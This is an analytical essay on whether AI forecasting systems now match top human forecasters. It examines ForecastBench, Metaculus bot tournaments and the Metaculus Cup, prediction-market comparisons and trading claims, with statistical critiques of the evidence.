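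If the July result holds up, AI systems matched the superforecasters well before even the superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would surpass them. The result doesn't yet prove that forecast wrong, because the survey asked when AI would beat the superforecasters and the institute claimed only parity.

Another respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." This is a problem for Cassi's first place, because the best of 273 scores is likely to be a lucky one and the institute's p-value compares only Cassi with the superforecasters. The 50-day wait removes only some of the luck. Chance is a harder explanation to defend for the results as a whole, since three companies came close to the superforecasters overall and 17 submissions ranked above them on dataset questions. Still, systems in the same rounds answer the same questions, so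 a favourable set of questions could improve many of their results at once.

### The new human round

The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, researchers will not need to extrapolate from 2024. They could also compare the two groups' forecasts question by question, which would make an equivalence test more practical.

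Good Judgment said that repeating the 2024 design would "merely reset the clock". It wanted a continuing competition on questions from public and private decision-makers, with several formats and time horizons, regular updates, and forecasts on an open dashboard.

No report of results from the new round had turned up by early December 2026. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". That claim is stronger than the institute's own conclusion.

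de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, was more cautious. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought that they were close, and he took the institute's "parity" to mean only that the two were statistically indistinguishable. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has a commercial interest on the opposite side from Good Judgment's.

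## Metaculus's bot-only tournaments

In most seasons, Metaculus has its Pro forecasters answer new questions at the same time as the bots, whereas ForecastBench relies on human forecasts from 2024. The main weakness of Metaculus's comparison is that bots and Pros share only about 100 questions a season.

Metaculus launched the tournaments in July 2024 as the AI Forecasting Benchmark and introduced the name FutureEval in February 2026. The first four tournaments each lasted three months, and the later ones each last about four months.

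### How a season works

Like ForecastBench, the tournaments use only questions about future events. Metaculus gave this as one of its reasons for building the benchmark, because it makes the test hard to game through training.

Only bots may enter these tournaments. In the first season, each question stayed open for 24 hours. By spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. This schedule makes it impractical for developers to adjust each forecast by hand, and it means that all the bots work from nearly the same news. Only the forecast standing when a question closes counts, whereas elsewhere on Metaculus forecasters gain by answering early and updating often.

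Metaculus also tries to prevent copying. It doesn't show a Community Prediction on the bots' questions, and the Pros forecast in a private tournament that the bots can't see. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and discuss them.

These measures hide only the forecasts on Metaculus's own questions, so a bot can still look for a similar question on a prediction market. After the Q2 2025 season, 7 of 19 bot makers told Metaculus that their bots checked for forecasts on similar questions or markets. The Pros were also free to consult such forecasts.

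For the team that competes against the Pros, Metaculus picks the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros don't answer. There were 198 of these questions in spring 2026. If Metaculus used the shared questions instead, some bots would make the team because they had been lucky on those questions, and the team's score would be too high. Having 173 bots to choose from would make this bias larger. Metaculus used a more complicated selection method in 2024, and in Q4 of that year the team had only one bot.

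The tournaments rank bots by total score rather than average score, which stops a bot from finishing high after a few lucky forecasts. In spring 2026, FutureSearch's bot had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the two teams with this formula:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

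Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Suppose the Pros give an event a 90% chance, the bots give it 80%, and it happens. The bots' score is

100 × ln(0.80 / 0.90) ≈ −11.8

If the event doesn't happen, the bots gave that outcome 20% and the Pros 10%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.10) ≈ +69.3. If the event's true chance is 90%, as the Pros forecast, the bots lose about 3.7 points per question on average.

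The formula agrees with Metaculus's published general scoring rules, which define a forecaster's Peer score as 100 times the average difference between their log score and each other forecaster's. With only two forecasters, the average is a single difference, ln p₁ − ln p₂, which equals ln(p₁/p₂).

A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. On a numerical question, each member submits a probability curve over the possible values, and the team's forecast is the average of these curves. The formula uses the height of each team's curve at the true value.

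For a sense of scale, suppose every question has a true chance of 50%, the Pros always answer 50%, and the bots answer 30% or 70% at random. The bots would average about −8.7. They would average −20 if they missed by about 29 percentage points every time, and −1.25 if they missed by about 8.

### Six seasons against the Pros

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
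| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2. The bots were closer to the Pros in summer than in spring, but the summer score is less certain.

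The bots' score fell from −11.3 to −20.03 over the first four seasons, putting them further behind, but the drop is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Metaculus pointed out that the true score could have been about −15 throughout.

Even so, the bots showed signs of improving. One of the simple bots that Metaculus itself enters ran GPT-4o in all four seasons. It finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The bot hardly changed, so the competition had probably become stronger. This is rough evidence, because Metaculus made small changes to the bot's prompt and news source, and a bot's rank depends on how many weak bots enter.

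Wilson and Bash (2025), in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, suggested two reasons why this progress didn't show up against the Pros. The tournaments had only yes-or-no questions in 2024 but added multiple-choice and numeric ones in Q1 2025, and the bots did very badly on multiple choice. The Pros may also have improved by practising together. They later told Metaculus that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

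The rise of almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The change in the mix of question types explains little of it, since the bots' Q2 2025 score would have been about −18.7 instead of −20.03 with the spring season's mix. The two teams also disagreed much less, and the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to 18.

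Judging by the outcomes, that narrowing doesn't seem to come from easier questions, on which two teams can both answer 99% and get nearly the same score however skilled they are. In Q2 2025, 80% of the bots' yes-or-no questions resolved No, compared with 67% in spring 2026, so always leaning towards No had become a worse strategy.

The improvement may have been less sudden than the table suggests. Metaculus reported no comparison with Pros for its autumn 2025 bot tournament, so the bots could have improved steadily over the nine months or so between the two seasons.

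The spring results were also published late. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported them on 2 September, four and a half months after the season ended. Metaculus's own review from May, *AI forecasting in 2026*, still put the Pros far ahead. That was true of the results it used, but the bots had nearly caught up by then. A live benchmark can show clearly that AI forecasting has improved, but a delay in publishing the results can leave readers with the wrong impression for months.

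### Why 99 questions are too few

The spring interval shows how many questions it would take to find out whether the Pros were really ahead. The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of −1.25. For 99 questions, that distance is 1.984 standard errors, so

standard error = 3.62 / 1.984 ≈ 1.825

standard deviation per question = 1.825 × √99 ≈ 18.15

Suppose the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula adds 1.96, for the 5% level, to 0.84, for the 80% chance:

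questions needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.15 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,650

That would take more than five years at about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year. By then, the developers would have replaced every bot in the comparison several times. With 99 questions, the test has only about a one in ten chance of detecting a lead of 1.25 points, and it reliably detects only leads of about five points or more.

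One lucky question can offset the Pros' entire lead. In Q4 2024, the leading bot gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. In its comments, the bot put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was about $3.6 trillion. The Pros had the right figure and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish the year as the most valuable company, so the bot gained 124 points from its mistake. Spread over 99 questions, that is 1.25 points per question, the same as the Pros' lead in spring 2026.

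The 90% interval for the spring result runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points but not four. Five points is a generous margin. On questions with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster would have to be off by about 15 percentage points every time to have a five-point deficit. Metaculus did not call the result a tie, and noted that it lacked the data to conclude that the true score was zero.

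The Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, which is also some evidence in their favour. If each team had been equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The averages were still close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, as one would expect if the Pros were usually a little more confident than the bots. In the example of 90% against 80%, the more confident forecaster gains 11.8 points when the event happens and loses 69.3 when it doesn't.

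### Individual bots and bot teams

The Pros do better against the bots in individual rankings than in team scores. All ten Pros finished above every bot in Q1 and Q2 2025, and nine of the ten did in spring 2026. The best bot that spring, GreeneiBot2, came tenth. It averaged 20.5 points against the other forecasters, while the best Pro averaged 25.3. In the summer, Wilson found four Pros above every bot and six in the top ten.

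These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison. The spring averages had intervals of about six points or more on either side, and the best of 173 bots was probably lucky. The Pros' individual scores also aren't fully independent, because each Pro could read the others' forecasts and draw on the group's knowledge before the team's median was calculated. The bots had no such help, so they had more to gain from having their forecasts combined.

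The spring results fit this explanation. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A four-bot team had the highest score, but the differences among these small teams were well within the noise.

Larger teams of bots did worse. In the spring, performance began to fall once the team had more than ten bots and levelled off at about 50. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Weak bots probably share many of their errors, since they use similar models and read similar news, so adding enough of them moves the median towards those errors.

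### Results by type of question

| Bot team's score against Pros | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric questions | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The bots improved on every question type between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, which makes it less likely that a change in one format caused the jump. The gain was largest on multiple choice, but that result has the least evidence behind it, with only nine shared questions in the spring.

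The bots' lead on numeric questions is also based on a small sample, and the format gives them an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. A bot can submit a probability curve of any shape through the site's programming interface, while a person has to draw one by clicking on a screen. On a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, for example, a bot can give zero probability to every fraction and put a tall spike on each whole number. The spikes make the curve higher at the true value, which raises the score even if the bot's forecast is otherwise no better. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and, when it discovers a case, converts the question to a format that allows only whole numbers.

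### House bots that share one prompt

Metaculus runs its own bots with a single simple scaffold and changes only the model, to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. It entered 65 of these bots in spring 2026, though some tested different search tools instead of different models.

Most house bots search for news once, run the same prompt five times, and combine the five forecasts into one submission. The prompt, which is about 30 lines long, tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. It includes the question, the resolution criteria, a news summary and the date. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

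If two house bots differ only in their model, any real difference in their scores must come from the model or from how well the prompt suits it. These were the best four in spring 2026, scored against the other house bots:

| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
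| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |

The intervals overlap too much to name a best model. The evidence that longer reasoning helps is stronger. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256. The true chance is somewhat higher, because all the pairs answered the same questions. A year earlier the results had been mixed, and o3 had done worse at its high setting than at its standard one.

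Metaculus tested search tools in the same way, by giving eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and different ways of finding news. No tool was clearly the best. The interval for AskNews, the news service that most house bots use, overlapped even with the interval for a bot that did no research. Wang and colleagues did find large gains from search with more recent models. In Metaculus's test, one search by an older model may have added too little to detect with a few hundred questions.

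Metaculus also runs a continuous leaderboard that compares models, each in a simple bot, on most of the open questions on its site. The leaderboard sets GPT-4o's score at zero and includes human scores for comparison. In June 2026 the Pros scored 36.0, the Community Prediction scored 22.4 and the top model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 19.5. Yet no bot running Claude Opus 4.5 was among the top twelve house bots in the spring tournament. These two tests by the same organisation ranked the model differently, so small differences in rank probably mean little.

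### What a good scaffold is worth

For the first four seasons, the house bots did surprisingly well against bots that outside developers had spent weeks building:

| Tournament | Number of bots | Best house bot with the standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 4th |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 6th |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 1st |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 2nd |
| Autumn 2025 | 134 | 14th |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 18th |

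Metaculus concluded in 2025 that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. The house bot that won in Q1 2025 ran OpenAI's o1, which most outside developers had avoided because of its cost. But a scaffold could still improve a bot's ranking considerably. That same season, a hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot finished 8th using only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while the house bot with GPT-4o finished 44th.

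Few other scaffolds showed such an effect. In Q2 2025, most outside bots did not beat the house bot that used the same model. One exception was TomL2bot, built by a former Metaculus employee who had written the original house prompts. It averaged 9.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 4.6 for the house version, but the intervals overlapped.

By autumn 2025 nearly all serious competitors used a leading model, and differences between scaffolds began to show. The estimate that a good scaffold is worth nine months of model progress comes from that season. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the five best outside bots beat the simple house bot with the same model, GPT-5, by between 5 and 11 points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing one by the other gives

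5 / 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months

11 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2 months

Nine months is about the middle of this range. Alexander gives a similar figure, putting ordinary models about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

Metaculus chose the five best bots for this estimate after seeing the results, so some of their lead was probably luck. The estimate also describes the best scaffolds, not typical ones. The house bots already search for news and combine five forecasts, so the figure measures the gain over a simple scaffold. The gain over a model with no scaffold would presumably be larger.

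The house bots fell to 18th place in spring 2026, and outside developers' use of a newer model may explain part of that fall, along with better scaffolds. Metaculus leaves its bots unchanged for a whole season, while outside developers can switch models at any time. Nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.4, but none of the twelve best house bots did.

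The nine-month figure fits the results against the Pros. In May 2026 Metaculus projected from the trend on its model leaderboard that simple house bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. Nine months before that is September 2026, and by then the ten-bot team had come close to the Pros in two consecutive seasons, although no single bot matched the four best Pros in the summer.

### What the bot makers report

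Metaculus surveys bot developers after most seasons to find out which features of a bot are associated with high scores. In Q2 2025, bots that combined several forecasts scored about 1,800 points more over the season than bots that didn't, or roughly five points more per question. Development time correlated only weakly with score (0.20).

Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covers autumn 2025 and includes responses from 39 developers. Bots that used more sources of information tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42. The prize winners averaged about 28 language model calls per question, compared with seven for the others. Among the winners, capping forecasts to keep them from getting too close to 0% or 100% and calculating base rates rigorously were both associated with higher scores.

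The finding about base rates did not replicate. The use of base rates had a correlation of 0.38 with score among the winners in autumn 2025, but Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* reports a correlation of 0.02 across 41 bots in spring 2026. The two surveys covered different groups, but the drop still makes the earlier correlation a poor basis for advice.

Chance findings are likely in these surveys because Metaculus tests many features on few bots. In the spring it ran 33 tests, and four had p-values below 0.05. If no feature had any effect, one or two would fall below that level by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, Metaculus found no significant results. The strongest correlation was 0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. This correlation may well be real, since earlier seasons also showed that the choice of model matters.

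Developers' explanations of what makes a bot succeed conflict with some of the results. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* collected the views of 37 developers after the spring season, and a common view was that simple bots beat complicated ones. Yet GreeneiBot2, which won that season, runs several research processes at once. Its developer says it collects news from AskNews, searches with two other services, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Few developers can test each part of a bot separately, so a winning developer may not know which part helped the bot win.

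Bot builders can be more certain about what went wrong. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built the best open-source bot of spring 2026, traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a units error, and estimated that the bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. The units error alone was enough to cancel a one-point lead over a rival on each of 80 questions. Some of the differences between bots' scores therefore come from software reliability, which the scores can't separate from forecasting skill.

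## Open competition: the Metaculus Cup and prediction markets

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots answer the same questions over several months and can change their forecasts as news arrives. It is the most popular Metaculus tournament for human forecasters. Metaculus encourages developers to enter their bots to measure them against people, but only people can win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). A season has about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's election and whether the US would attack Iran. The autumn 2026 Cup runs from 28 August to 1 January, with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026).

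The bot-only tournaments close each question after 90 minutes and hide other people's forecasts. In the Cup, Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction while a question is still open, so both people and bots can borrow from the crowd. It also averages each forecaster's score over the life of the question, which rewards quick reactions. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and news on day 10 raises the chance of an event from 50% to 95%. One forecaster updates that day and another does so five days later. If the event happens, the first gains

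(5/30) × 100 × ln(0.95 / 0.50) ≈ 10.7 points

on the second, although both read the news in the same way.

Bots are well suited to this. De Neufville, who works with the company Preseen, reports that its bot monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel plans and read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government PDFs for another. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. The best human forecasters also use AI for research, so the Cup compares automated systems with people who may have AI help. De Neufville calls the Cup's results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

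### From 25th place to the lead

In June 2025 the best bot in the Metaculus Cup came 25th. That summer a bot from the startup Mantic came 8th of 549, according to a TIME article excerpted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Mantic's bot came 4th in the autumn. In spring 2026 Preseen's bot came 3rd, behind two people.

Bots did even better in the summer 2026 Cup. On 20 August, while the Cup was still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people were next, benshindel with 621 and Hippopotamus_bartholomeus with 588. Bots from Cassi and Mantic followed with 557 and 533, and bots held five of the top ten places overall. Earlier in the season, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%.

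These placings look more impressive when the field includes everyone who entered. Many entrants answer only a few questions and have no real chance of a high total. Metaculus enters one of its own simple bots, and its results show how much the size of the field matters:

| Season | Best bot | Metaculus's simple bot, among all entrants | Same bot, among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
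| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the simple bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but the bottom half of those who answered most of the questions. Its rank is the same in both columns, so everyone who finished above it had also answered most of the questions. Mantic's eighth place in 2025 was therefore eighth out of about 50 serious competitors, not 540, which is still a strong result.

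### What luck can do in fifty questions

The difference between two forecasters' scores on a single question varies a lot. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, its standard deviation was about 18 points for the bot team against the Pros. If two Cup entrants differed by a similar amount, the standard deviation of the gap between their totals after 50 questions would be

18 × √50 ≈ 127 points

laertes finished first, 40 points ahead of benshindel and 128 ahead of Mantic, which came fifth. Two equally skilled forecasters would finish at least 40 points apart about three times in four. The figure of 18 is a rough guide, because individuals probably disagree more than teams do, while averaging over a question's lifetime may reduce the noise.

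In a large field, there is also a good chance that some entrant gets lucky. If 50 serious competitors were equally skilled and ten of them were bots, a bot would win one Cup in five, and at least one bot would reach the top three about half the time. Preseen's third place therefore fits well with the best bots and the best people being about equal, and gives little reason to rank either group above the other.

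A company could improve its odds by entering several versions of its bot. In the same imaginary field, a single entry has a 6% chance of reaching the top three. If a company has five entries with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one does is 28%. Versions built on the same model would make many of the same mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller. Outsiders would find it hard to check for multiple entries, because usernames don't always reveal who runs a bot.

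Repeated success is much better evidence. Mantic's bot finished in the top ten in summer 2025, autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and was there again on 20 August. If all 50 serious competitors were equally good, each would have about a 1 in 625 chance of doing this, and the chance that at least one of them would is about 8%. Mantic is therefore probably better than the typical serious entrant. Preseen has been less consistent. Its bot came third, but a few months later, partway through the summer season, Astral Codex Ten found it in 40th place. Four of the spring top ten, two people and two bots, were in the top ten again at that point. If all 50 competitors were equally good, we would expect about two.

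In November 2026, Alexander claimed that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people, based partly on the Cup. The Cup standings support "equal". Wilson reported that the Pro forecasters' lead in the summer bot tournament was too small to distinguish from zero, which also supports "equal". The strongest evidence for "beat" comes from Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, where Preseen's bot came first, ahead of every human entrant. In July, Alexander had judged bots and people too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

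### Market prices as the opponent

Market prices are available for thousands of questions, and they are a fairly reliable standard. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers checked about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms and found that events generally happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied. However, forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Biased prices are easier for a forecaster to beat, though calibrated prices can be beatable too.

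A benchmark can use a market's questions without using its prices. Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 settled ones on Polymarket, but they compared the models only with the base rate and acknowledge that they don't know how far the models were from the market. They did find that newer models did no better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 higher, and therefore worse, than Claude Opus 4.1's on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference.

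The study's cutoff date is flawed in a way that should have favoured the newer models. Li and colleagues treated all questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to every Claude model, yet they list January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data. That model may have seen some of the outcomes, but it still did no better than Sonnet 4.5. Without search, even a newer model may have little information that helps it answer questions about current events.

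In November 2025, Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, announced AIA Forecaster, a system that can search for information. Several agents research a question separately, and a supervising agent then investigates their disagreements. A final statistical step corrects the tendency of language models to stay too close to 50%. In *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, Flahavan calls it the first verified system to match superforecasters on ForecastBench, where it scored 0.108 against their 0.111 (lower is better). However, the test used two rounds whose answers were already known, and the system's developers found leaked information about the outcomes in 1.65% of the search results.

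Bridgewater also ran a live test on 64 market questions in August 2025, so the answers could not have leaked. The system scored 0.100, but its developers said the sample was too small to distinguish its performance from the market's. Without search, it scored about 0.36, much worse than always answering 50%.

On heavily traded markets the AIA Forecaster did worse than the price. Yet a combination of its forecast and the price did better than the price alone. This can happen because a weaker forecaster may make different mistakes. Let M be the market's Brier score, A the AI's, and C the average product of their errors on each question. If the AI's forecast gets weight w and the price gets the rest, then

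Brier score of the combination = (1 − w)²M + w²A + 2w(1 − w)C

If C is less than M, the combination beats the market when w is small enough. Suppose the market scores 0.100, the AI scores 0.120 and C is 0.090. Giving the AI a weight of 25% lowers the score from the market's 0.100 to 0.0975. The weight has to come from earlier questions, because a weight fitted to the same questions can never make the combination look worse than the market.

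For anyone who can already see the market price, testing whether a model's forecast improves on that price when the two are combined is more useful than a simple ranking. On ForecastBench, simple runs of language models added almost nothing to the market price. The AIA Forecaster's result suggests that research and a good scaffold can add information that traders have missed, though the improvement may be small.

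The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, restricting what the AI could know at each date. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the AI did not beat the market but was no worse. According to Good Judgment, whose forecasters were in the comparison, the AI started from Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices before the September 2025 meeting. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that relies on market prices will usually match the market, whether or not it understands the Federal Reserve.

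Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives two examples, both chosen after the fact. In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. They were right, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 worse on the Brier score. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen decisions, most of which probably held few surprises. The second example is from 2023, when futures markets swung towards predicting an end to rate rises after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and the Federal Reserve kept raising rates.

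Some other financial results come from comparisons with forecasters who are easier to beat than a market. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared estimates of company earnings from the startup Samaya with those of Wall Street analysts, and the AI won 40 times out of 50. If the two were equally good, the chance of at least 40 wins would be about 1 in 80,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But companies usually report earnings above analysts' estimates, so a forecaster who always guessed slightly higher than the analysts could win most of these comparisons without knowing anything about the companies. Share prices are harder to beat because investors already expect earnings to exceed the estimates.

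Companies' advertising claims based on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that uses prediction markets, have a similar limitation. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* reports that the company's model, Foresight V3, ranked first there, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, although it is 10 to 100 times smaller. Specialized training can evidently compensate for size. But ranking first among models doesn't show that any of them beat the market, and both rivals are now old. The company also advertises a 69% cut in calibration error on live Polymarket questions, but that figure compares the model with its own untrained version.

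### What trading profits show

If an AI can beat market prices, it should be able to make money by trading. Astral Codex Ten reports two such claims. The founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. A founder of FutureSearch said the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which is designed to make money whether shares in general rise or fall. FutureSearch also claimed similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, believes both founders, but the figures come from the founders themselves.

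If the Kalshi claim is accurate, it is hard to explain by luck. The founder's money would have grown from $35 to $2 million, a factor of about 57,000. If every bet were fair, the account's expected value would stay at $35, so no betting strategy could have more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million. Survivorship bias could explain the result only if tens of thousands of people had tried something similar, or if the $35 was one of many stakes and the others went unreported.

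Such a profit does not require unusually good judgment, though. Suppose an AI finds contracts that cost 50 cents, pay $1 if an event happens, and have a true chance of 55%. It does best in the long run by betting 10% of its money each time, and its money then grows at an average logarithmic rate of

0.55 × ln(1.10) + 0.45 × ln(0.90) ≈ 0.0050 per bet

Growing by a factor of 57,000 takes about 10.95 / 0.0050 ≈ 2,190 bets, or 73 a week for 30 weeks. This ignores fees and limits on how much anyone can bet at a given price, but Alexander describes these systems as betting on hundreds of markets a week. An edge of five percentage points improves the expected Brier score by 0.0025, which is a tenth of the gap between the public and the superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 survey and far too small for most benchmarks to detect.

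So the profits are good evidence that the AI has some advantage over the other bettors, but weak evidence of its size. The advantage can also come from speed. A person may need hours to find a mispriced contract and can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can search all day and trade within minutes of a news report. Its speed would earn money even if a careful person, given the same report, would reach the same probability.

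Traders can also choose their opponents, whereas every system on a benchmark must answer every question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that sport made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, and that one Polymarket contract on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week had drawn $686,000. Winning money from sports fans who bet on their own team is weak evidence that a system can forecast wars or elections. The Kalshi trader told Alexander that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for what remained.

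Luck is a more plausible explanation for the share portfolio's gain. If the annual returns of an unskilled market-neutral fund had a standard deviation of 15%, about one such fund in 20 would gain 25% or more in a year by chance. Many companies are trying to beat the stock market with AI, and those that lose money have little reason to report their results to a blogger.

A developer could separate judgment from other advantages, such as speed, by publishing a timestamped forecast for every market its system considered, including those it chose not to bet on. Others could then compare each forecast with the market price at that moment and with the price a day later, once traders had absorbed the news. An advantage that disappeared within the day would have come mostly from speed. In Dominus's check on ForecastBench, no entry beat the due-date price after correction for multiple tests. That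 check is closer to this standard than any of the trading claims.

Even if AI really had better judgment than the market, that wouldn't show that it is better than the best human forecasters. As Alexander points out, they probably beat markets too, and hedge funds such as Bridgewater try to hire them.

### Whether people are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", because events are partly random, and that human performance is already close to the limit. They contrast this with chess, where human limitations left computers a lot of room to do better.

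Part of this is certainly right, since even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can't get a perfect Brier score. If trained people's estimates are usually off by about ten percentage points, that forecaster's score would be only 0.01 better than theirs.

Nobody knows how close the best forecasters are to the limit of what can be predicted, because the true chances can't be observed. Harford notes that superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best AI systems 68.8, both closer to the 50 for always answering 50% than to a perfect 100. Scoring 100 would require knowing the outcomes. If every question had a true chance of 10% or 90%, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would score 70, and the superforecasters would be almost at the limit. They could be far below it if much of what looks random depends on facts that a better researcher could find.

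In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the problem to weather forecasting. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day six months ahead, but six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990, and meteorologists can predict some features of the coming season, such as whether to expect a strong El Niño. Weather forecasting has a limit, but forecasters kept improving for decades before reaching it. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things but says he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction.

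De Neufville's experience with Preseen suggests one reason people may fall short of the limit. He used to think that hard-to-explain judgment was central to forecasting. He now thinks people often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI has time to look up a base rate for almost every step. If he is right, some human error comes from a lack of time and could be reduced. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction allows people to use tools, and that a team with a good search assistant would close most of the gap.

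AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, which both sides would expect at this stage, so the results so far don't settle the disagreement. The prediction is about geopolitics, so success in finance or sport wouldn't count against it. A single tournament win wouldn't count against it either. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* gave a 98% chance that this would happen in at least one tournament before 2030. That forecast doesn't require any further AI progress, because if bots and Pros stayed equal, with an even chance of winning each season, the bots would have a 99.9% chance of winning at least once in ten seasons.

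A fair test would put the AI against a team of trained forecasters with ordinary software, on the same geopolitical questions at the same time, with no market prices for either side to copy. The organizers would also need to decide beforehand what counts as "meaningfully" better. One candidate is a Brier score lead of 0.025, the gap between the public and the superforecasters in 2024. If scores varied from question to question as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market did on ForecastBench, about 50 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead that large. Detecting a lead of 0.010 would take more than 300 questions.

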